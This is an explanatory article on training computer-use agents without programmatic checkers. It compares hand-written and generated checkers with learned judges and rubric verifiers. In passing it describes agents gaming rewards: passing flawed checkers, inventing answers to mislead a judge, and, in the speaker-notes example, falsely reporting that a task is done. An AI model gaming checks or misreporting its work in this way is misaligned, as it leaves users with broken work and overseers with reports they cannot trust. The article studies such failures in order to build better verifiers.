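# Learned Reward Models for Computer-Use Agents: Training Without a Programmatic Checker

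## What does training a computer-use agent require, and what is missing when no program can check its work?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out instructions by operating a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus on a website, desktop or phone. A user might ask it to book a table, fill in a spreadsheet or change a setting. The agent receives the screen as an image and responds by clicking, typing and scrolling, so it can use software that has no programming interface.

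Developers train computer-use agents partly on recorded examples and increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. For some tasks, a program called a checker can compute the score by inspecting the files or database the agent was supposed to change. Many everyday tasks have no checker, so developers use a reward model, a second model that reads the record of the attempt and estimates whether it succeeded.

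### Screenshot, reasoning, action

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced the model behind the Operator product, describes a cycle of perception, reasoning and action. The model receives a screenshot, writes out its reasoning about the next step, taking earlier screenshots and actions into account, and then outputs an action, such as a click at particular coordinates. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use*, a separate program called the harness runs every action the model returns, captures the updated screen, sends it back to the model, and repeats this until the model returns no more actions.

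Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation for the Claude models lists 17 operations, including a left click, typing, scrolling and a zoom that returns one region of the screen at full resolution. Claude can also return a short batch of operations in a single response, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The record of the attempt may then have no image of the screen between the click and the typing.

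The model's own output normally ends the loop. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop applications, in which the agent outputs DONE when it judges the task finished and FAIL when it judges the task impossible. Otherwise, the run stops at a step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments. DONE is the agent's prediction that the task is finished, and it can be wrong. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result, and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot and assess the outcome after each step.

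The full record of one attempt is a trajectory. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), which documents an agent for desktops, phones and browsers, writes it as a sequence of steps, each made up of a thought *t*, an action *a* and an observation *o*:

τ = (t₀, a₀, o₀), (t₁, a₁, o₁), …, (t_T, a_T, o_T)

Filling in a form may take a few steps, while a multi-stage workflow may take hundreds. The agent model acts as a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action. Given the instruction, the history and the current screen, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next thought and action, and training changes these probabilities. The agent samples from them, so the same policy can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

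### From imitation to scored attempts

Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model to reproduce example trajectories step by step. It gives an agent basic competence, but the examples cover only some of the screens it will meet. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points to a known result about imitation: one early mistake can lead to a screen that no demonstration contains, where further mistakes are more likely, and in the worst case the accumulated error grows with the square of the number of steps. Interfaces also change after the demonstrations are recorded.

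Rejection sampling lets a model attempt each task several times and keeps only the accepted trajectories as training data. *Evolving in Tasks* (2025) used verification code to decide which trajectories to accept, and among the successful attempts at a task it preferred those with the fewest steps. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combined the two methods to train small models to judge agents' work. It fine-tuned them on about 1,270 verification records that a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, had produced, after discarding the records whose verdict disagreed with a checker.

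Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts. The agent usually receives a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, with no reward for intermediate steps. Hu and colleagues put typical trajectories at 50 to 200 steps, so a single number has to serve as feedback on all of them. Reinforcement learning can still improve on imitation alone. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 websites, it raised UI-TARS-2's score from 83.7% after fine-tuning to 88.2%.

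Training therefore requires a verdict on each attempt even before reinforcement learning begins. In ByteDance's training cycle, trajectories that pass a validation function join the fine-tuning data for the next round, while the rest go to an earlier training stage meant for broad, less polished knowledge. If the function wrongly passes a failed attempt, the next round of fine-tuning trains the model to imitate it.

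### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Much of the work on computer-use agents relies on group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect and compares each result with that estimate; ByteDance used a version of it for UI-TARS-2. GRPO does without the second network. It runs the policy several times on the same task and compares the attempts with one another. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt *i* is

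A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Take eight attempts at one task, the group size Wang and colleagues used when they trained a desktop agent, and suppose three succeed. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each success then has an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484, about +1.29, and each failure one of −0.375 / 0.484, about −0.77. Successes count for more here because they are the rarer result. Had seven of the eight succeeded, each success would have earned only +0.38 and the one failure −2.65.

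The update makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the text of the others less probable. To keep the policy from changing too much at once, the method clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities and adds a penalty when the policy drifts from a reference copy. With one score per attempt, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token, or word fragment, in the attempt. All the reasoning and clicks in a successful trajectory therefore get +1.29, including a detour through the wrong menu. Over many attempts, the effects on the detour cancel out if it is equally common in successes and failures, and training discourages it only if it is more common in failures.

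When all eight attempts receive the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adds that this holds however many of the attempts were wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic scoring, reports that some training pipelines filter such groups out. A reward model must therefore separate good from bad attempts at the same task, because the policy would learn nothing from one that accepted everything.

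### Speaker notes on every slide

Suppose the instruction is "put speaker notes on every slide and save the file". This is a simplified version of an OSWorld task in which a user has a presentation and planned remarks on the desktop, has copied the remarks into the notes of some slides, and wants the agent to do the rest.

After the agent stops, OSWorld's evaluation scripts fetch the relevant files or application data from the virtual machine and run a function that compares them with what the task requires. For this task, a simple script could open the saved presentation, read the notes field of each slide and compare it with the planned remarks. If any field were empty, the reward would be 0. OSWorld can also save open files before collecting them, and a checker for this task would have to leave that step out to avoid rewarding an agent that never saved its work.

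The final screenshot shows only one slide, with its notes if the notes pane is open. The version on disk may also differ from the version in the window. Earlier screenshots help with the slides the agent edited, but not with slides the user filled in beforehand and the agent never opened. A click on "Save" in the action history is weak evidence that the file was saved, since a dialog about the file format may have opened afterward and still be open.

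Hu and colleagues formalize this gap by separating the state of the environment, which includes files, databases and application memory, from the observations the agent receives. A checker reads the state, or the relevant part of it, while a reward model that works from the trajectory has only the observations. Wang and colleagues point out that different application states can produce identical screenshots. They examined 33 OSWorld cases in which the recorded trajectory lacked the evidence needed to judge the outcome, although someone could still have found it by looking through the application. Reading the screenshots more accurately would not settle such cases, though the count of 33 does not measure how common they are.

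Failure is also easier to prove than success. A single slide without notes proves that the agent failed, but proving that it succeeded requires checking every slide and the saved file. The agent may therefore have failed even if a reader finds no errors in the trajectory.

### Tasks with a checker, with an answer, and with neither

For the browser games in ByteDance's training data for UI-TARS-2, short scripts read the score, level or remaining lives directly from the running program. The speaker-notes task is similar, because a program can inspect the result.

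Other tasks ask for information and come with a reference answer. ByteDance built questions from Wikipedia pages by removing the most revealing details and making the rest vaguer. One question describes a band through its members' home towns and earlier groups, then asks which record label it signed with. The agent finds an answer using the browser, and a language model compares it with the reference answer. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* classes these tasks as deterministically verifiable, which slightly overstates it because a model makes the comparison. Still, comparing two short answers is far easier than judging a whole trajectory, and it involves no screenshots.

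The remaining tasks are open-ended and have neither a checker nor a reference answer. ByteDance generated such tasks for 690 websites and scored the attempts with UI-TARS-2 itself, after training it further to do so. On a live website, the record that would show whether an attempt succeeded is often in someone else's database, which a developer's program cannot access.

Access is only part of the difficulty, because people may also disagree about what counts as success. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, give the example of a user who asks for a table through one booking site and gets it through another. They judge success by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, given the user's primary intent. By that standard, using the other site is acceptable unless the user insisted on the first, and so is rounding $5.95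 to $6, but buying a warranty nobody requested is a failure. These conventions are sensible, but another team could choose different ones, and a reward model trained under one set would then look inaccurate when judged by the other. A programmatic checker depends on the same kind of choices, which its author makes in advance and writes into the code.

### What a score can measure, and how it can be wrong

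An outcome reward measures whether the agent achieved the user's goal, while a process reward measures how well it worked toward that goal. Rosset and colleagues compute the process reward from a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, by dividing the points earned by the points available on the criteria that apply. The two rewards can differ. Suppose an agent finds the right product but then meets a login page and has no password to enter. It can get full marks for process because it made no mistakes, and still fail on outcome because the user doesn't have the product.

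In reinforcement learning, "process supervision" has another sense, which *DeepSeekMath* uses: giving a separate reward at the end of each reasoning step, so that different parts of one attempt can receive different advantages. The rubric score covers several sub-goals but is still one number for the whole trajectory. In the sense relevant to training agents, a process reward model scores individual steps or groups of steps, while an outcome reward model gives the trajectory one score.

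Either kind can make two kinds of error. A false positive, which is more clearly called a false success for computer-use agents, is a failed attempt that is accepted. A false negative is a successful attempt that is rejected. Gupta and Joshi define the false-positive rate as the probability of a reward given that the attempt failed, and the false-negative rate as the probability of no reward given that it succeeded. These rates are often reported as their complements, failure recall (the share of true failures rejected) and success recall (the share of true successes accepted). Checkers also make both kinds of error.

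The GRPO formula shows how a single wrong verdict spreads through a group of eight:

| True result | Verdicts | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 successes | All correct | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 3 successes | One failure accepted | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 successes | One success rejected | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| No successes | All correct | none accepted | 0 |
| No successes | One failure accepted | +2.65 | −0.38 |

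With three real successes, a false success raises one failed attempt's advantage from −0.77 to +1.00 and weakens the push towards the real successes. A false negative trains the policy away from a good attempt, but it strengthens the push towards the two remaining successes. An error does the most harm in the group with no successes. Correct verdicts would have left the policy unchanged, but one false success gives a failed attempt an advantage of +2.65, about twice what a real success gets in the first row. Groups like this are most common on tasks the policy cannot yet do.

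## How far can programmatic checkers be stretched?

One way to avoid learned reward models is to write more checkers. A checker catches errors that no screenshot shows, and it gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same state. If the verdict is wrong, a developer can find the faulty line and fix it. The main obstacle has been labor. According to Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, writing one task by hand, with its starting files and its checker, takes an expert hours. Coding agents can now do most of that work. If they do it well, developers would need learned reward models only for tasks that no checker can cover.

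### What a checker looks for

One CUA-Gym task asks the agent to pad employee numbers to five digits with the spreadsheet function TEXT. The numbers are in cells A2 to A6, and a correct formula in B2 would be `=TEXT(A2,"00000")`, which turns 42 into 00042. After the agent stops, the checker presses Ctrl+S to save any unsaved work, opens the file and adds up points:

| Points | What the script looks for |
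|---|---|
| 0.40 | B2 starts with `=TEXT(` and contains `00000` and `A2` |
| 0.30 | B3 to B6 each start with `=TEXT(` and contain `00000` |
| 0.30 | Each formula mentions the cell beside it in column A |

The script checks only the text of the formulas, not their results. It would give full marks to `=TEXT(A2,"00000")&"X"`, copied down the column, which adds a stray letter to every number. It would give only 0.30 to formulas that put TEXT inside an IF so that blank rows stay blank, although these also do what the user asked. The script had passed all of CUA-Gym's quality controls.

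### Why checkers fail

The IF formula is a valid outcome that the checker's author did not foresee. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a learned reward model built to replace checkers, lists such unforeseen outcomes as one of three weaknesses of checkers. OSWorld has had many such cases, according to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), in which XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the benchmark, describes its repairs. One task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and an agent can reasonably include the empty line between them or leave it alone. The lab had marked another task, customizing the background in the code editor VS Code, as impossible because it had not thought of using an extension.

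Checkers also depend on the software they inspect. A program that reads presentation notes cannot read a browser's bookmarks, so each application needs its own parser, which an update may break.

On live websites, a correct reference answer can go out of date. Wan and colleagues give the example of a question about who a company's chief executive is, where the answer changes when the company appoints a new one. Speedtest.net removed the export function that one OSWorld task relied on. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed 361 OSWorld tasks and found that about 10% rely on live data. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York City, and the checker looks for elements at exact positions in the code of a TripAdvisor page. If TripAdvisor rearranged the page, the checker would fail every agent.

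### Repairing OSWorld

Before releasing OSWorld in April 2024, its developers spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks. Over the next 15 months they collected about 300 reports of problems, and a team of about ten spent roughly two months fixing them. XLANG Lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

The team mostly changed the checkers and left the instructions alone. Where an instruction allowed several results, it added reference solutions and gave full marks for matching any of them. The revised checkers also accept a range of shades for colors, ignore currency signs in spreadsheet cells, and, for some web tasks, check the page's address instead of its code. The team replaced a ticket site that blocked automated visitors with a similar one. Some failures began during setup, before the agent did anything. One setup script placed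 the cursor by pressing the down arrow eight times, which went wrong if the word processor was still loading, so the team made the setup wait for files to open.

Many of these repairs make a checker accept more outcomes, which reduces false negatives but can also make it accept failures as successes. Epoch AI describes a task in which the user finds a spreadsheet's cells too big and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The checker tests only whether the zoom level has fallen from 260%, so it would accept an unusable 10%. Other checkers are too strict. A car-rental task gives only the dates, but its checker also requires pickup and return at noon.

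Epoch AI reviewed a version of OSWorld that included the 2025 repairs and still found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, which suggests that a large repair effort can leave many faults behind. Some of those errors are hopelessly ambiguous instructions, so the figure does not measure how often checkers give wrong verdicts.

### How checkers compare with human judgment

Wan and colleagues quote a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9% for rule-based checkers on AgentRewardBench, a benchmark of web-agent trajectories with human labels. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, and recall (success recall) is the share of successful attempts that were accepted. For every 100 true successes, the rules accept about 56 and reject 44, while also accepting about 11 failures, so their main error is rejecting good work. These figures cover only web tasks, where pages change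 and a goal often has several acceptable answers, so checkers for desktop files may do better.

Wan and colleagues also ran a judge based on OpenAI's coding agent Codex over about 1,000 trajectories from OmniGUIRewardBench, a benchmark whose labels come from checkers. The judge and the checkers disagreed on 71 trajectories. A person reviewed these without knowing which verdict came from which source, and sided with the judge on 48 and the checkers on 23. Those 48 cases put the checkers' error rate at about 5% of all the trajectories. The true rate could be higher, because nobody reviewed the trajectories on which both methods agreed and might both have been wrong.

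### CUA-Gym: generating the task and the checker together

CUA-Gym uses language models and coding agents to produce an instruction, a starting environment and a checker as one set. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes the instruction and lists the files and application states it requires.
2. An agent called the Generator writes two scripts. One builds the starting state on a virtual machine, and the other builds an example of the finished task on a second machine.
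3. A separate agent, the Discriminator, writes the checker. It can read the instruction and inspect the state of both machines, but it cannot open the Generator's scripts.
4. The system runs the checker on both machines. The finished state must score 1 and the starting state 0. Both of the Generator's scripts must run without errors, and the checker must contain no forbidden shortcut, such as awarding points just because a file exists. If any of these five conditions fails, the agents revise their work, for up to five rounds.
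5. Models from several developers vote on whether to keep the task.
6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each remaining task several times. The checker and a prompted judge both score the attempts, and if their average scores differ too much, the checker goes back for revision.

Step 3 separates building the solution from writing the checker because an agent that does both tends to test for its own construction steps. The separation can also expose mistakes in the solution. In a task about two budget scenarios, the Generator had copied the pessimistic figures into the optimistic scenario. The checker scored this solution 0.65, and the Generator corrected it in the next round.

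Step 4 tests only two states, the untouched one and a single solution. It cannot show how the checker treats a different valid solution or a near miss, which helps explain how the employee-number script passed. Claude's attempts test the checker on more states, but the pipeline then needs a prompted judge, which is itself a reward model, to spot a bad checker.

The votes removed about 3,100 tasks and Claude's attempts removed another 1,278, leaving 32,112 (the project's website gives 32,122). The remaining tasks span 110 environments: 16 desktop applications and 94 imitations of web applications, which coding agents also built. Real websites require logins, limit traffic and cannot be reset between attempts. An imitation can start from any state a task needs, and after the attempt it gives the checker a list of everything that changed.

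### What agents gained from CUA-Gym

Wang and colleagues trained two open-weight Qwen3.5 models on 10,858 of the tasks, after a short round of fine-tuning on successful attempts by Claude. They used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that compares the new and old probabilities of whole attempts instead of single tokens. The table gives success rates on OSWorld-Verified and on WebArena, a benchmark of cloned websites that were not part of the training:

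| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before and after | WebArena, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.5% → 62.1% | 40.8% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 62.2% → 72.6% | 54.0% → 56.0% |

The smaller model's gain on OSWorld-Verified seems to come from reinforcement learning, since the model scored only about 53% after the fine-tuning. Of three runs with about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, the one with the most tasks reached the highest score, and its score showed no sign of leveling off. For comparison, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026.

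Partial credit may have contributed. Unlike pass-or-fail rewards, CUA-Gym's checkers can rank attempts even when the whole group fails. In an expense-report task, for example, an attempt that does everything except the chart scores 0.85. The policy then learns from the more complete attempts, but it also learns from work that a user would send back.

Wang and colleagues ran their largest experiments only once each, so they cannot say how much the scores would vary between runs. Both benchmarks also rely mainly on checkers, so part of a higher score could come from agent behavior that satisfies a checker but not a user.

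### OpenComputer: one inspection program per application

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma et al., 2026) builds checking code for each application instead of each task. For each of 33 desktop applications, a coding agent writes an inspection program with about 18 commands on average. Each command reports or checks one part of the application's state, such as a browser's bookmarks or the contents of a saved document. The agent tests the commands on the running application, using cases that should pass and cases that should fail, and fixes any command that gives a wrong answer. New tasks can then reuse these commands. The 1,000 finished tasks have about seven checks each, and the reward is the share of checks that pass.

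Testing did not find every error in the checkers. Wei and colleagues had a strong agent attempt 450 simple tasks and compared the checkers' verdicts with a language model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checker was wrong on 76 of those, about one in six of the 450. An automatic repair loop fixed 68 of the 76.

They then compared the checkers with human verdicts on 120 attempts. The repaired checkers agreed with people on 113 (94.2%), while a model judge that used the actions and screenshots from each attempt agreed on 95 (79.2%). The judge missed errors that were tiny on screen, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. Before the repairs, the checkers had agreed with people only 85.2% of the time, so more than half of their final lead over the judge came from a repair process that relied on a language model to find the faults.

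This result seems to conflict with the 71 disputed cases, where the human reviewer more often sided with the judge, but the two comparisons used different judges and different checkers. OpenComputer's checkers were new and freshly repaired, and they covered only tasks that Wei and colleagues had selected because a program could check them. Checkers do very well under those conditions, but this result is weak evidence about older checkers or tasks chosen for other reasons.

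Wei and colleagues offer OpenComputer for training as well as evaluation, but they report results only for existing agents, so there is no reported training gain to compare with CUA-Gym's.

### Tasks that stay out of reach

The clearest gap in programmatic checking is live services. CUA-Gym's imitations of them leave out logins, connections to other services, network delays and rare server failures, so agents cannot learn to handle these by training on the imitations. Using the real service brings back the problems the imitations were meant to avoid. For example, Xie and colleagues let evaluators skip OSWorld's eight Google Drive tasks because their setup often fails. A script that reads local files also cannot confirm a real purchase, but a verifier that operates the computer could check the order page.

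Other software does not expose data that a checker can read. Hu and colleagues point to older systems in finance and healthcare, industrial control systems and closed-source applications that people can operate only through the screen. Many desktop programs with graphical interfaces can still be checked because they save files that a script can open. Checking becomes difficult when the application keeps its data on a vendor's server or in an undocumented format.

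Checkers are also hard to apply to stored trajectories, because a checker needs the computer's final state and a recording usually contains only screenshots and actions. To train their reward model, Wan and colleagues gathered 11,094 trajectories from existing datasets. These cover 1,473 applications, more than ten times the number of environments in CUA-Gym. To use checkers on them, someone would have to rebuild each starting state and replay the actions, and the replay might turn out differently. OpenComputer saves the final state of its test runs so that a revised checker can run on it again, but this doesn't help with recordings that lack the final state.

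A checker that reads only the final state also misses what the agent did to get there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checker cannot distinguish a clean edit from one in which the agent destroyed the user's data and then recreated it.

Some goals, such as drawing a picture, have so many acceptable results that no one could list them all, as Wan and colleagues point out. Even for a simple diagram in the drawing program Draw.io, a script can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the boxes as the user intended. Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks out of their benchmark because a program could not fully check them. That number probably understates how common such tasks are, because their generator had already filtered out ideas whose results it could not inspect.

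## What does a reward model read, and how does it reach a verdict?

When a task has no programmatic checker, a reward model has to judge the outcome from the trajectory. A 50-step run produces about 50 screenshots, and the deciding evidence may be one line of text in one of them. Reward models differ mainly in how they extract that evidence.

*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) writes the verdict of an outcome reward model as

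r̂ = f(I, τ′, R)

where f is the judging model, I the instruction, τ′ the part of the trajectory that the model receives, and R the conditions for success. The result r̂ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In a simple judge, τ′ is the last few screenshots and R is little more than the instruction itself. More elaborate judges spell out R for each task and search the trajectory for a suitable τ′.

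### Early judges

Early judges were general vision-language models with a prompt. According to Rosset and colleagues, the judge in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Jiayi Pan and colleagues, 2024) used only the last screenshots. The evaluator for WebVoyager, a web-agent benchmark from the same year, received up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer but not its actions, so an agent could mislead it by inventing an answer. WebJudge (2025), which does not use the final answer, extracts key points from the instruction, rates each screenshot for relevance, and judges from the highest-rated screenshots and the full list of actions.

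*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure used in DigiRL (2024), a method for training agents that operate phones. The judge goes through the screens in order, asks at each one whether the agent has reached the goal, and stops at the first yes, so every screen is another chance to accept a failed run. If the judge wrongly says yes to 3% of screens where the goal has not been reached, and its errors are independent, it will accept a failed run of 20 screens with probability 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. ZeroGUI (2025) instead showed the model the last two screenshots and asked for a single verdict. When Li and colleagues ran both procedures with Qwen3-VL-235B, precision was 66.6% for DigiRL's and 85.5% for ZeroGUI's, while recall was about 70% for both.

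Another line of work, which includes WebRL (2024), trains a model to be the judge. Li and colleagues object that such models need expensive data and do poorly on unfamiliar software.

Developers can also ask several models the same question, or ask one model several times, and take a vote. The judge becomes stricter as they raise the number of yes votes required, from one to all of them. The gain in accuracy may be small. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges and found that a majority vote among three top models beat the best single model by only about one point, because the models tend to misjudge the same trajectories.

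### Five screenshots and the full text

To score an attempt at an open-ended task, UI-TARS-2 reads the full text history and the last five screenshots, then generates a score for task success. The screenshots are limited to five so that the input fits in the model's context window, which is the amount it can process at once. ByteDance calls this a generative outcome reward model because the network that writes the agent's thoughts and actions also generates the score.

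ByteDance improved the model's judging with purpose-made annotations and single-turn reinforcement learning, in which each attempt is one judgment rather than a series of steps. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* reports an F1 score of 83.8 on 300 human-labeled trajectories, though with a relatively high rate of false successes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

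Similar designs are still in use. The evaluator in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) receives the task and the last five images, and its yes-or-no verdict becomes the reward. It also estimates the agent's progress from 0 to 1, but only to check consistency.

The last five screenshots can leave out a document needed to judge the run, as in the speaker-notes task. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes a failed run in which the agent should have copied the planned remarks from a document, notes.docx, but typed each slide's own content into the notes. Suppose the presentation has twelve slides and the user has finished seven. The agent opens notes.docx early on, makes this mistake on the other five slides, saves the file and reports that all the remarks are in place.

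The last five screenshots would show slides with text beneath them, and the history would list a sensible series of actions. A careful judge might detect that the typed text repeats the slides. But this judge never receives the early screenshot of notes.docx, and only that screenshot shows what the user wanted beneath the slides.

### Why not show the judge everything?

An obvious remedy is to include every screenshot. Wan and colleagues tested whether this makes the evidence harder to read. They took 123 trajectories in which a single screenshot was enough to judge the outcome, and always gave the judge that screenshot. They then added either other screenshots from the same trajectory or, for comparison, noise images that took up the same number of tokens.

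As the real screenshots accumulated, F1 fell from 68 to 61. Precision fell from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly, so the judge was accepting more runs, and more than half of those it accepted were failures. With noise images, F1 stayed level up to eight images and then rose, so the length of the input can't explain the drop. Wan and colleagues attribute it to plausible details in the other screenshots, which distract the model from the decisive screenshot.

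The judge in this test was CUAJudge, from *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026), running on the small model Qwen3-VL-8B. Under that paper's strict evaluation prompt, a run passes only if the agent satisfied every key point and made no extraneous changes, and the final screenshot shows the correct state. Strict wording alone does not seem to protect a small model from this kind of distraction.

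Results for other judges are less alarming. Sun and colleagues varied the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen, and each judge's accuracy changed by only two or three points, with no trend. Their judges also received the agent's thoughts and actions as text. Removing that text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts, whereas rerunning the same judge on the same input with some sampling randomness changed 6% to 9%.

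The two experiments measured different things, because an extra screenshot in Sun and colleagues' test could add evidence as well as distract the judge, while Wan and colleagues had already supplied the evidence, so their padding could only distract. The padding result also comes from a single 8B judge and may not hold for larger ones. Sun and colleagues' result suggests another problem, that judges rely heavily on the agent's own account of what it did. In the speaker-notes run, that account ends with a false claim of success.

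### Writing the criteria first

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues developed for web tasks, settles what counts as success before it looks at the trajectory. It then searches for evidence on each point separately:

1. A model writes a rubric from the instruction alone and marks any criterion that applies only under some condition.
2. It scores the rubric once from the agent's actions and text, without screenshots.
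3. It rates every screenshot for relevance to every criterion. With T + 1 screenshots and N criteria, the ratings form a matrix of T + 1 rows and N columns.
4. For each criterion, the system selects the k highest-rated screenshots and prefers later ones in a tie. The model writes down what each selected screenshot shows about that criterion.
5. The model uses this evidence to decide which conditional criteria apply and whether the rubric's assumptions were correct.
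6. It scores the rubric again with the visual evidence. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the screenshot takes precedence.
7. A separate pass looks for side effects that nobody requested.
8. A last judgment decides the outcome, success or failure, and the system then locates and classifies any errors.

Relevance scores give each criterion its own small set of screenshots. Rosset and colleagues show the relevance matrix for a task in which the agent must look up the top-rated men's face wash in GQ or Men's Health and order it from Amazon. The run has 14 screenshots, each scored against three criteria. One screenshot from the middle of the run scores 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the other two criteria. The last screenshot scores 0 for identifying the product, 6 for finding it on Amazon and 10 for progress toward the purchase.

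The order of the steps matters. When an earlier version wrote and scored the rubric in a single call, the model tended to invent criteria that fitted whatever the agent had done. Models also add requirements the user never mentioned. For a task about finding a concert and then songs by its performers, an early rubric required ticket information and web links. The run scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Removing the three invented criteria raised the score to 5 out of 6, and the run passed.

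In symbols, the process score is

r_proc = Σ earnedᵢ / Σ maxᵢ, with both sums over the criteria *i* in A

Here A is the set of criteria that apply. One of Rosset and colleagues' examples asks what it costs to select a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi on given dates. If there are no such flights, the agent should say so. The third criterion is therefore conditional:

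| Criterion | Direct flights exist | No direct flights |
|---|---|---|
| Run the specified search | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Find out whether direct flights are available both ways | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Report the price of a window seat | 1 of 4 | does not apply |
| Process score | 10/13 ≈ 0.77 | 9/9 = 1 |

The flights existed, so the agent scored 0.77. If there had been none, the missing price would not have counted against it. The verifier uses the screenshots to decide whether the flights existed, and if it missed them, it would give a poor answer full marks. Rosset and colleagues count a process score of 0.8 or more as a success when they need a yes-or-no label, so this mistake would change the label from failure to success.

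The scoring is also meant to penalize each mistake only once. In one task, the agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest last name and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth. The outcome still counted as a failure because the user got the wrong answer.

The side-effect pass covers mistakes that the original rubric did not anticipate. In one case, an agent asked to compare two shops' shipping costs for a car part also put the part in the shopping cart. The rubric did not prohibit this, so the verifier added a criterion. A side effect lowers the process score according to its seriousness and nearly always makes the outcome a failure.

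In the speaker-notes run, the rubric might require the planned remarks on every remaining slide, no changes to the finished notes, and a saved file. The useful screenshots for the first criterion are those of notes.docx and the five slides the agent filled in. If the selected screenshots include the document and at least one of these slides, the verifier can detect that the texts differ and reject the run.

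But the five slides and the document make six useful screenshots, and k is 5 in the typical run that Rosset and colleagues describe. The document appears early, so the preference for later screenshots would count against it in a tie. If it is dropped, the verifier has five slides with plausible notes but can't check those notes against the document. A rubric with one criterion per slide would help, but the model writes the rubric before the number of slides is known.

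For a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier makes 65 model calls: three to prepare the rubric and score it from the text, 47 to rate the screenshots, ten to extract evidence, and five for the remaining judgments. Some of the benefit seems to come from this design, since giving WebVoyager's evaluator and WebJudge the verifier's underlying model closed only part of the gap in agreement with people.

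Much of the design consists of detailed rules, such as keeping trivial faults separate from critical ones, that an expert worked out over three weeks by reading trajectories. The prompts alone run to about 2,000 lines. Rosset and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write the prompts from scratch. In about a day it reached roughly 70% of the expert version's quality, mostly through small adjustments.

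The verdicts also vary between runs. With identical prompts, the verifier's agreement with human labels ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rosset and colleagues trace this to the rubric, which differs from run to run. The system can repeat its final scoring steps and take the median or majority result, but this does not remove the variation because every repetition uses the same rubric.

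### Checking milestones, then auditing them

A rubric written in advance cannot refer to events in the run. OS-Themis instead starts from the trajectory and picks out the steps that success depends on. It uses four agents, each a separate role for a vision-language model.

The Selector reads the trajectory and lists milestones, each with a step number, the change that should be visible at that step, and the reason it matters. In a photo-taking task, the milestones might be reaching the camera preview and capturing the photo. The Verifier then checks each milestone using only the action and the screenshots just before and after it. It outputs yes or no, and for a no it also gives on-screen evidence, such as a missing confirmation dialog.

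Next, the Reviewer looks for gaps in the list. It may object that a milestone is too easy to satisfy, or that nothing confirms the final state persisted. The Selector and Verifier then revise the milestones and check them again until the Reviewer has no more objections or the system reaches a limit. Finally, the Judge reads the whole exchange and the trajectory and gives the verdict.

Li and colleagues removed one agent at a time, using Qwen3-VL-235B for all the roles. The labels come from OmniGUIRewardBench and therefore from checkers:

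| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agents | 88.0% | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| No Selector (checks every step) | 83.3% | 79.7% | 88.9% |
| No Verifier (assumes every milestone succeeded) | 81.9% | 77.2% | 90.1% |
| No Reviewer | 86.9% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| No Judge (requires every milestone to pass) | 52.5% | 89.7% | 5.0% |

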